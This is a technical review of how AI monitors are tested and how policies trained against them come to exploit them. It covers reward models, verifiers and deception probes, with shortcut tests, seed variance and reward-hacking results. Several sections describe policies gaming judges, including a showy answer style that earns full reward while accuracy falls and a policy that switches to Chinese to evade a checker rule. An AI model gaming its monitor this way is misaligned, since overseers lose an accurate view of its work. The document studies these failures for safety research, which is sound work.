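Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the source of the difference among the 100 BERT models. They took the ten best and ten worst on the word-overlap items and joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of another. Joining a good model to a bad one did little harm at early layers but lowered accuracy in roughly the last quarter of the layers. Since this comparison needed only ordinary test data, it might help a developer notice that two monitors work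 differently. However, the researchers had already sorted the models by their HANS scores and didn't test whether the method could sort them without those scores.

### Why conflict sets swing more than ordinary tests

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found large swings between neighbouring checkpoints as well as between seeds. They traced most of this instability to test items that change together. If a conflict set contains hundreds of sentences built from a few templates, a small change in the model can flip many of them at once. For N items, each with variance v across runs, and an average correlation ρ between items,

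variance of accuracy = (v / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If a model gets each of 500 items right half the time, so v = 0.25, and the items are independent, its accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.2 points across runs. If the correlation between items is 0.1, the standard deviation is 16 points, and doubling the number of items barely reduces it. The usual standard error, which assumes independence, describes how precisely a test measures one checkpoint, not how much accuracy would differ at another checkpoint or seed.

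The swings are still real even though the items are correlated. OLMo3's fall from 81% to 0% was probably closer to one change in the rule it applied than to 400 separate mistakes, but a monitor whose rule changed this way would still misjudge every item the rule covers.

### When runs fall into two groups

When training runs split into clusters, hardly any run may score near the average over seeds. Zhao and colleagues found that their 80 retrained language models split into two clusters. They found a similar split in small models they trained from scratch to turn statements into questions. The question examples in the training data fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences that distinguish the rules, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn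 either rule consistently.

This kind of split can make one run look like a breakthrough. Suppose a training method produces a good monitor in 30% of runs with a small dataset and in 40% with a larger one. A developer who trains one monitor on each has a 28% chance (0.7 × 0.4) of getting a failure on the small dataset and a success on the larger one. That would look like a threshold in the amount of data, even though the success rate rose by only ten percentage points. The chance of the opposite result is 18% (0.3 × 0.6). Zhao and colleagues compared separate runs, so their explanation doesn't cover OLMo3's reversals within a single run.

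In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. Accuracy on held-out preferences was nearly the same within each group, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time in both summarisation and dialogue. Some of those disagreements must have been between responses of similar quality, so not all were errors. But the models were clearly not interchangeable, despite their similar accuracy.

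### Reward models that get worse late in training

A reward model can also get worse during its own training. In *RM-R1*, reward dropped late in the cold-start run, which had no prior examples of good reasoning, after the model's written judgments had grown steadily longer. The warm-start run had such examples, and its reward did not drop. In that run, the model earned 1 for choosing the preferred response and −1 otherwise, so an average reward of 0.6 would mean that 80% of its choices were right.

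The cold-start run used a different reward formula, so its drop in reward is harder to translate into accuracy. A model can also lose reward because its output becomes unreadable, even if its judgment hasn't gotten worse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a run in which a small Gemma model's accuracy and its reward for correct formatting both fell to zero. A repeat run with the same seeds didn't collapse. That model wasn't a monitor, but its collapse is a reason not to conclude too much from the single drop in *RM-R1*.

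The cold-start model's written judgments suggest that it relied on surface features. Comparing two answers about sickle-cell disease, it praised the one with the longer and tidier list, which included symptoms that aren't typical of the disease. The warm-start model gave factual accuracy the most weight and chose the other answer. This is only one example, and the researchers selected it. But in a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, cold-start training raised the average RewardBench score from 85.8% to 89.5%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 95.8% to 92.5%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 86.3% to 94.4%.

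Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, give a reason why such training might fail late. Their reward model compares answers to questions about images, and with a standard reinforcement-learning method its training collapsed around step 150. That method subtracts the batch average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share p of the judgments are wrong, and rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, each wrong judgment gets the value

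−√((1 − p) / p)

This is −1 when half the judgments are wrong, but about −16 when only one in 256 is, so each remaining mistake has a larger effect on training as the monitor improves.

To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues discard any value more than three standard deviations from the average and limit how far one update can move the model. With these changes, training remained stable. But if rewards are based only on whether a judgment is right or wrong, the formula above implies that the cut-off discards every wrong judgment once fewer than 10% are wrong, so it could stop a good monitor from learning from its rarest errors. The researchers show the collapse in training curves, not in held-out accuracy, so we don't know how much discriminative ability the model lost.

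### What one good checkpoint supports

A saved checkpoint doesn't change, so a monitor that does well on a sound conflict set today will do about as well on the same items next month, apart from any randomness in how it writes out its checks. The reversals in OLMo3 don't cast doubt on that, but they matter if the developer keeps training the monitor, as in FABSVer, where one model both solves problems and verifies its answers. They also matter if the developer switches to a later checkpoint and assumes the old test result still applies.

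One good run is weak evidence that a training method works reliably. At 95% confidence, a single success rules out only success rates below 5%. Five successes in five runs rule out rates below 55%, and ten in ten rule out rates below 74%.

The seed that scores best on one test set may be mediocre on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that small changes to an image won't change a classifier's output. For classifiers of handwritten digits, scores on two test sets had a correlation of at least 0.97 across seeds. For classifiers of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31.

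## Tests that separate tracking correctness from using a shortcut

A monitor that tracks correctness and one that relies on a shortcut can have the same accuracy on an ordinary test set. Telling them apart takes items on which the two would behave differently, or evidence about how the monitor reached its verdicts. Researchers use five main kinds of test:

| Test | Procedure | Result expected if the monitor tracks correctness |
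|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Change an output's style but not its correctness | The score barely moves |
| Sensitivity | Change one decisive step but not the style | The score drops |
| Matched groups | Compare outputs with every combination of shortcut and correctness | Correct outputs score higher with or without the shortcut |
| Stated reasons | Check the reasons the monitor writes for its verdicts | Right verdicts come with sound reasons |
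| Transfer | Test on data that other people built in another way | Discriminative ability holds up |

### Editing the style or the substance

An invariance test starts from outputs with trusted labels. The tester reformats, pads or paraphrases each output, then measures how much the monitor's score changes and how often its verdict changes. If neither changes much, the monitor doesn't depend on the edited features, at least for those outputs.

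*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used such edits to reverse the preferences of four reward models. When the question was when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, the reward model at first preferred the right answer, August 2, 1776, to the wrong one, July 4. Its preference reversed after the researchers added a warning to the right answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a note to the wrong answer that it was helpful and safe.

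The example also shows that neutral edits are hard to write. An answer whose text describes it as misleading is arguably worse, so a good monitor might score it lower. Paraphrases are safer, but here GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote the words that most affected the reward until the preference flipped. This search proves that damaging paraphrases exist, but it doesn't show how often ordinary rewording would have the same effect.

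Invariance tests need to be paired with sensitivity tests, because a monitor that gives every output the same score passes any invariance test. Suppose a solution takes 20% off a $20 total and gets $16. If the tester changes every $16 to $18 and keeps the length, layout and tone the same, the score should drop. The tester has to change every $16, since a leftover one could lower the score by creating a mismatch, even if the monitor never checked the arithmetic.

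Adding "not" to a sentence is an even smaller edit. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note that earlier probes trained to tell true statements from false ones misclassified negated versions of their training statements. Negation reverses a statement's truth and changes little else, so those probes can't have been tracking truth alone.

Passing a sensitivity test shows only that the monitor catches errors of the kind the tester inserted. A wrong number is easy to insert, but making a proof leave out a case takes more than changing a single step. Running both tests on the same solutions and comparing the sizes of the effects also helps. If padding raises the score by 0.5 and breaking the key step lowers it by 0.4, a padded wrong solution could outscore the original correct one, even though the monitor responded to the error.

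### Crossing length with correctness

Matched groups require no editing. Suppose a test set has 1,000 solutions, half of them correct, and the correct ones tend to be long. Two monitors judge them all:

| Group | Solutions | Monitor A accepts | Monitor B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 400 | 80% | 95% |
| Short, correct | 100 | 80% | 20% |
| Long, incorrect | 100 | 20% | 80% |
| Short, incorrect | 400 | 20% | 5% |

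Each monitor classifies 800 solutions correctly. Each accepts 80% of the correct solutions and 20% of the incorrect ones, so even Youden's J is the same, at 0.60.

Among solutions of the same length, whether long or short, monitor A accepts correct ones 60 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, while monitor B does so by only 15 points. When correctness is held fixed, length doesn't affect A's acceptance rate but changes B's by 75 points. On a test set with 250 solutions for each combination of length and correctness, A's accuracy would still be 80%, but B's would be 57.5%.

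Matching solutions on length doesn't control for other differences between the groups. For example, the short correct solutions might mostly answer easy problems, so it is better to draw all four groups from the same problems.

Wrong labels also distort this test more than an ordinary one, because they can make up a larger share of the small conflict groups. If 5% of the labels in the example were wrong, 20 of the 400 long correct solutions would be labelled incorrect, and 5 of the 100 long incorrect solutions would be labelled correct. The long incorrect group would then contain 115 solutions, 17% of them mislabelled, and a perfect monitor would appear only 83% accurate on it. It is therefore worth rechecking the labels of conflict items by hand.

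RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, varies style independently of quality. In its Easy part the better response has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard part the worse one does. *DynaCF* reports results for a 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences with the usual loss. The model chose the better response 91.3% of the time on the Easy part and 41.3% on the Hard part. The Hard score is below chance, so style often outweighed quality.

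### Measuring sensitivity to style during training

*DynaCF* makes the invariance test part of training. Before training starts, a set of rules produces edited versions of each preferred response, with plainer formatting, less padding or a more neutral tone. During training, the current model scores the original and the edited versions against the same rejected response. If m is the original margin and m′ the margin after an edit, then

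sensitivity = average of |m − m′| + μ × share of edits that reverse the preference

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

where μ sets the penalty for reversals. The pair's loss is multiplied by the weight. If a single edit reduces the margin from 1.2 to 0.8, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the pair counts for 0.6 of its usual amount. The model therefore learns less from pairs it is currently judging by their style.

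The timing of the measurement made a large difference to the 4-billion-parameter model:

| When the researchers measured sensitivity | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 91.3% | 41.3% |
| Once, before training | 88.7% | 38.5% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 90.0% | 40.2% |
| Throughout training | 91.1% | 50.0% |

Measuring once before training was worse than not measuring at all. The researchers think this happened because the model had not yet formed the preferences that would later depend on style, so the early scores reduced the weight of the wrong pairs. Updating the scores more often gave steadily better results. This is some of the most direct evidence that a shortcut test's result applies to one checkpoint and can be out of date by the next.

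The remedy only partly worked. The 4-billion-parameter model ended at chance on the Hard part, and an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. The method tests only the preferred response, and pairs keep their full weight when the rules produce no valid edit. The measure also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward would double the margin changes.

### Right verdicts for unsound reasons

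A monitor that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, each under 100 characters. One response broke the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly preferred the other response, but it based this on that response's emoji, clearly labelled options and a heading that promised "Under 100 Characters". It had not checked the length, so a response that only claimed to meet the limit might have fooled it. A larger model, o3, reached the same verdict after finding three of the four differences that the human annotators had listed.

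*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studied whether such reasons matter when a monitor trains a policy. It compared two judges, language models that write an analysis and then pick the better of two responses. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with the annotators' comments, the judges were almost equally accurate, at 74.7% for RRM-32B and 74.1% for Qwen3-14B. But 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with unsound reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. RRM-32B's share was also higher on two other benchmarks, by 17 and 26 percentage points.

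Each judge then supplied the rewards for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside benchmarks, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. The two judges differ in more than the soundness of their reasons, so this comparison alone can't show that unsound reasons caused the decline.

To put verdicts and reasons into one number, Lai and colleagues used the share of all items on which the judge was right and its reasons were sound:

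fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − share of right verdicts with unsound reasons)

For RRM-32B this is 0.747 × 0.41, or about 0.31, and for Qwen3-14B it is 0.44. Across all the judges used to train policies, the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.947 with the policy's average benchmark score, while ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.366. The gap was also large on the other two benchmarks, where the correlations were 0.924 for fidelity and 0.382 for accuracy on one, and 0.963 and 0.220 on the other.

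These correlations are based on only seven judges, and the collapsed run strongly influences them. Without RRM-32B, the correlations on HelpSteer3, recalculated from the published tables, are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity is still the better predictor, as it is on the other two benchmarks, but six judges are too few to establish a difference of that size. The results still show that the one disastrous judge could be identified in advance by its fidelity but not by its accuracy.

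Lai and colleagues also trained judges by reinforcement learning. They rewarded one version for any correct verdict and the other only for a correct verdict with sound reasons.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Right verdicts with unsound reasons | Fidelity score | Average score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
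| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

The policy scored 53.9 before training. Rewarding verdicts alone made the judge slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse, so accuracy and soundness can move in opposite directions during a monitor's training. In the same policy comparison, the judge trained on verdicts had lower fidelity than the untrained one, yet its policy did marginally better, which is an awkward result for the fidelity score. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, training on verdicts barely changed the share of unsound reasons on HelpSteer3 and raised it a little on the other benchmarks.

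### Who grades the reasons

Gemini-3-Pro, a language model, assessed whether the judge's reasons were sound by identifying the decisive differences in a reference explanation and checking whether the judge had mentioned them. It had also written the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, it merged comments from several annotators. The other two benchmarks have no comments, so it was given the correct verdict and wrote a justification for it. Its instructions were to fall back on tone, brevity or formatting when the responses had no material difference, so some of the reference explanations may themselves rely on shortcuts.

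Lai and colleagues compared Gemini-3-Pro's grades with human grades of the explanations for 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and found an F1 of 0.90. That is good agreement, but a grader that accepted every explanation would have an F1 of 0.75 if people had accepted 60% of them, the share Gemini-3-Pro accepted for this judge. Gemini-3-Pro also had the lowest share of unsound reasons among the models compared, at 5.6%. It may well be the best judge, but being marked against its own explanations gave it an advantage.

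Wang and colleagues relied less on a model's opinion. They started with annotators' comments, used GPT-5 to split each comment into separate points, and asked every monitor for its five most important reasons. A language model then matched the reasons to the human points, and each reason could count towards at most one point. The score is the average share of human points that the monitor recovered.

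Swapping the grader for a stronger one hardly changed the scores (R² = 0.983), probably because matching two short statements is easier than judging an argument. The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human points, and o3-mini recovered a little over half as many as o3 despite similar accuracy. A monitor with good judgment may still score low if it lists real flaws that the annotators left out.

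The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) lists the problems in a mathematical proof and then scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Training rewards the verifier when its score matches an expert's, so a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns the same reward whether the errors it lists are real or invented. The developers therefore trained a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems exist, and they report that this greatly reduced the number of invented ones.

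A check like this catches invented flaws but can miss omissions. If the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* reported a real but trivial gap and overlooked a fatal one, its report would contain nothing false, so the check could pass it. The meta-verifier is also a learned monitor, so it needs testing as much as the verifier does.

All of these methods assume that the written reasons are the ones the monitor used. But a monitor could learn to write good explanations and still choose by length, and Natarajan and colleagues note that models' written reasoning does not always reflect how they reach an answer. Editing the response can test this. If a judge rejects a response for exceeding a word limit, shortening it to fit should change the verdict or at least the explanation.

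### Transfer to data built another way

A transfer test evaluates the monitor on data with different prompts, sources or labelling methods, which ideally lacks the quirks of the training data. In the ideal case described by Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, the features that make a response good have the same distribution in both datasets, and only the shortcut stops predicting the label. A large fall in accuracy then suggests that the monitor relied on the shortcut. Real datasets rarely differ only in this way, and a monitor may also do worse on new data because the items are harder.

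Some of the most detailed results from 2026 are about deception probes, which classify a model's statements as honest or deceptive. These probes should track honesty rather than correctness, but they can also learn shortcuts. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 by giving it the same factual statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. They dropped the last five tokens of each statement so that the probes would learn from the instruction's effect on the model instead of from whether the statement was true. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of lies in more realistic situations.

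| Probe | Average AUC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard pair of instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each type of deception | 0.797 |

The best single probe gained 0.032 over the standard one, and the matched probes gained 0.108. The 0.108 is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each dataset's probe after seeing how every probe scored on that dataset. Some of the gain seems real. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best of 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets that each contained one known type of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

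Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so testing only on held-out examples from the same source would have made the problem look solved.

On one dataset, in which models lie under pressure, the standard probe had an AUC of 0.374, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one scenario, a model instructed to protect Boeing's reputation answered truthfully about the company's software problems, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have been responding to the model's departure from its assigned role.

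They conclude that deception comes in several kinds and that a monitor should target the kind its users worry about. If so, a probe may transfer poorly because "deceptive" means different things in different datasets, rather than because the probe learned a shortcut.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found evidence that shortcuts are at least part of the problem. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its AUC was 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Probes trained on those two datasets reached 0.936 and 0.869, so the activations contained the information needed to detect both kinds of deception.

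The researchers then split the role-playing activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. They used labels from the new datasets to pick 14 or 15 components on average, then retrained the probe on role-playing data with only those. Its AUC rose to 0.929 and 0.832. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set and appeared to encode surface features of the role-playing data. The researchers based that interpretation on a language model's descriptions of examples and did not test it by changing the components.

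A probe can also transfer well only because both datasets contain the same shortcut. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) trained and tested probes across five datasets of deception and five of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Probes transferred very well within a cluster but poorly between clusters, so a developer whose second dataset came from the same cluster as the first would have missed the problem.

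To fix this, they had the model play characters such as a spin doctor and a whistleblower, and found the directions that separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones. Probes limited to three of these directions transferred better between most pairs of datasets, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

### Shortcuts that nobody listed

The main objection to these tests is that they find only the shortcuts someone thought of. Researchers have to suspect length, for example, before they think to pad a solution or sort solutions into long and short. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects five biases chosen in advance, including length, exclamation marks and bold text, and acknowledges that the method might not work for others. The objection applies less to transfer tests and stated reasons, which don't require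 a list of suspected shortcuts. But a failed transfer test doesn't identify the shortcut, and a monitor's stated reasons may omit it.

One response is to build a reward model that avoids shortcuts without anyone having to specify them. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a model's internal representation into two parts and let only one affect the reward. A second predictor tries to recover people's preferences from the other part, and training removes whatever helps it do so. The researchers report less reliance on length and sycophancy, but both shortcuts were already known, and it isn't clear why the method should exclude every shortcut. If length predicts the training labels, training may keep it in the part that affects the reward.

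Another approach is to look for shortcuts inside the monitor. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* trained a small classifier to distinguish pairs whose paraphrases had reversed a reward model's preference from unedited pairs. For one Llama-based model, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time with the autoencoder's features and 50.9%, about chance, with the raw activations. Tracing the features back to the text pointed to the added phrases and trigger words, though the results for paraphrases were more diffuse. The features help locate a cue, but the classifier learned from kinds of edit specified in advance, so this is not yet a search for unknown shortcuts.

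*RewardExplainer* (2026) comes closer. The researchers generated explanations of a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, filtered them with counterfactual tests, and grouped the remaining explanations into six suspected shortcuts. Many testers would have guessed redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language, but a third shortcut, uncertainty expressed in numbers, is less obvious. Fine-tuning on data built from these suspected shortcuts improved three reward models on two tests of bias.

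The most complete search is *UNMASK*, which proposes shortcuts from the data and then checks whether a trained classifier uses them. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate samples. For each remaining pattern, another language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern.

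In MNLI, the training data that produced the word-overlap shortcut, the procedure found ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six, with the same result for all three seeds. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, was a strong predictor in the data, but neither model used it. A monitor may also ignore a cue in its training data, so finding one is only a reason to test whether the monitor depends on it.

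As a control, the researchers ran the procedure on film reviews, where the predictive patterns were words of praise or criticism. They found that the classifier used none of the 13 patterns they could test, since its prediction hardly changed when an edit replaced such a word but kept the review's sentiment. In a manual check, 94 of 100 edits preserved the right label. But an edit often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect of any one pattern may be too high.

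Such a search can miss known shortcuts. In a dataset of online comments, earlier researchers had labelled mentions of eight identity groups, because classifiers tend to treat such mentions as signs of toxicity. Without using those labels, *UNMASK* found patterns covering six of the eight groups but missed "male" and "female". Picking the ten single words most closely associated with the toxicity labels found none of the eight groups.

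Code-based rules can't detect patterns that are hard to program, such as a topic or a style of argument. In the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. This result doesn't show whether that part has no surface cues or has cues that the rules can't describe.

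## Why an accurate monitor can fail once a model is trained against it

All the tests described so far measure a monitor's static accuracy, meaning its accuracy on outputs collected in advance. A developer who plans to train a policy on the monitor's judgments cares more about its online usefulness, which is how good the policy becomes as measured by an independent reference.

A monitor that is accurate on a test set can fail during training because the policy's outputs drift away from those in the test set. Some wrong verdicts also do more damage than others, because they push the policy further or in a worse direction. And if the monitor wrongly accepts a certain kind of output, the reward leads the policy to produce more of it, so a mistake that was rare in the test set can become the usual case.

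### A less accurate judge that trained a better policy

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from a monitor's own checkpoints. The researchers trained models to write short stories. Stories have no answer key, so they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to stand in for one, using 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories and counting the story with more votes as the better one. This model, the Gold judge, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers then used it to label more pairs and trained smaller judges to reproduce its labels.

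Some of the smaller judges, called Answer-Only, pick story A or B immediately and learned by ordinary fine-tuning. Others, called Thinking judges, write out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. Each trained judge then supplied the preferences for training a policy. At every step, the policy wrote two stories for the same prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the update favoured the winner. If the judge chose a different story in each order, the pair was dropped.

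The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge at seven points and trained a policy with each copy.

| Judge's training step | Static accuracy | Gain since previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.7% | |
| 50 | 61.5% | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 64.5% | 3.0 |
| 150 | 68.7% | 4.2 |
| 200 | 71.5% | 2.8 |
| 250 | 79.2% | 7.7 |
| 300 | 82.3% | 3.1 |

The Gold judge rated the policy trained against the step-250 checkpoint above the one trained against the step-300 checkpoint, even though the step-300 checkpoint was 3.1 points more accurate. The researchers plotted the policies' ratings as fitted curves and gave no figure for the gap. They didn't repeat the experiment with other seeds, so the result shows that the most accurate checkpoint can fail to train the best policy, but not how often this happens.

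The jump after step 200 may be a transition. The static test has 1,000 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a rise of 7.7 points is too large to be noise. It is less clear that the rise was steeper than the earlier trend. It exceeded the previous rise of 2.8 points by 4.9 points, but that difference has a standard error of about 3.5 if the scores are independent. Using the same pairs at every checkpoint probably reduces that error, but picking the steepest of six gaps makes a large difference more likely by chance. The scores also count yes-or-no verdicts from a single run, so a steady improvement crossing a cut-off could have produced the same curve. Whatever the cause, a developer who waited for accuracy to level off would have passed over the better teacher.

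### Thinking judges and Answer-Only judges

The two kinds of judge showed a similar reversal. Thinking judges had higher static accuracy at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak Elo rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the 95% interval for the gap was above zero.

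Policies trained by Thinking judges also fell further after their peak, by 130 points on average compared with 60. In one run, the Gold rating dropped from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while the rating from the policy's own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, although the two scales aren't comparable. With a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end of training. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they didn't test this.

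The Gold judge is the weakest part of the comparison. It is an Answer-Only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may share preferences with the Answer-Only judges. When a different Qwen model compared 80 pairs of the policies' best stories, it preferred the Answer-Only story in 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the best Answer-Only stories began with the same line, which suggests a high Gold rating doesn't guarantee good writing. Shared preferences are less of a concern for the checkpoint result, because it compares two Thinking judges. But that result still relies on the Gold judge to determine which policy is better, and it covers only creative writing.

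### Selecting outputs compared with training a policy

Static accuracy is a better guide when the monitor only selects among outputs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2*, most of which have one good response and three bad ones. They then had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers that a fixed policy had written to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. The models' scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

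The researchers also used 17 of the reward models to train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Policies trained with low-scoring reward models tended to be worse, so the test was useful for ruling those models out. But reward models with test scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the policy's benchmark average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained by direct preference optimisation.

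Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. They had been built from a different starting model than the policy's, or trained on prompts from a different source. Weakening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its original behaviour didn't solve the problem. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own starting model, instead of downloading the reward model with the best score.

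Picking the best of 16 samples leaves the policy unchanged, so the monitor keeps scoring the same kind of output, whereas each PPO update changes the outputs it will score next. The PPO results may understate the problem, because they come from the best intermediate checkpoint in each run and leave out any later decline.

Earlier work had already found that held-out accuracy is an incomplete measure of a reward model or judge. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models with nearly equal accuracy often chose different responses, and Lai and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the policy it trained. Gupta and Joshi describe accuracy as a coarse guide. In one set of experiments they cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than when it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

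Stopping a reward model's training early isn't a general remedy either. Eight of the 18 best new reward models in *RewardBench 2* had trained for two epochs instead of the usual recommendation of one, and the extra epoch did not in itself harm the policies trained with them.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a verifier's errors depend only on whether a solution is correct. If the policy solves a share x of problems, its average reward is FPR + J·x, where J is Youden's J. Training that compares each response with the group average uses the difference, which on average is

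correct solution: TPR − (FPR + J·x) = J·(1 − x)

incorrect solution: FPR − (FPR + J·x) = −J·x

With a perfect verifier, the differences would be 1 − x and −x, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J. For the monitor in the first section, with a J of 0.5 and a policy that solves 20% of problems, a correct solution gets +0.4 instead of +0.8 and an incorrect one gets −0.1 instead of −0.2, so both signals keep the correct sign at half the size. Many methods also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the signal again but not its direction.

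Experiments broadly agree. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which a Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of MATH problems even with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, which leaves J at 0.2. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%.

The theory has limits, since a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J was 0.4. The balance of errors can matter too. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, the policy reached 20.8 when the verifier made no errors. With verifiers that had a J of 0.3, it reached 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. A model that learns more slowly also ends up worse if the developer stops training at a fixed step.

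A policy can improve even when trained on a signal that contains no information. Random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards. The gain mostly disappeared on a newer exam, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Possible explanations include test problems in the model's pretraining data and a training method that amplifies behaviors the model already has. Whatever the cause, a policy's improvement doesn't prove that its monitor is good. This is a problem for the whole literature because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

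### Why errors with a pattern are worse

Real monitors rarely make mistakes at random. They tend to wrongly accept or reject outputs that share some recognisable property, and a policy can learn to produce or avoid that property.

In an invented example, a policy answers in two styles. Its plain style is right 50% of the time and its showy style 10%, and it uses the showy style for 5% of its answers. A verifier judges plain answers perfectly but accepts every showy one. It therefore accepts all of the policy's correct answers and only about 9% of its wrong ones, which gives it a J of 0.91. But the plain style earns an average reward of 0.5 and the showy style earns 1, so training favours the showy style. If the policy switches to it completely, its success rate falls from 48% to 10% while its reward rises to 1.

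The earlier monitor, with random errors and a J of 0.5, gives the plain style an average reward of 0.55 and the showy style 0.35. Training against it improves the model, though more slowly than a perfect verifier would, whereas training against the verifier with the much higher J makes the model worse.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that produced these effects. The researchers trained two language models to add and subtract long decimals, using rewards from an exact checker into which they had planted errors. Because the checker was a program rather than a learned monitor, they knew every true answer and could track each error rate throughout training.

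With no planted errors, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's success rate rose from roughly 20% to 85.6%. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false rejections also mostly delayed it, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. That checker's J was close to 0 at first, but the policies learned to avoid the rule, one by switching to Chinese, and then improved at the arithmetic.

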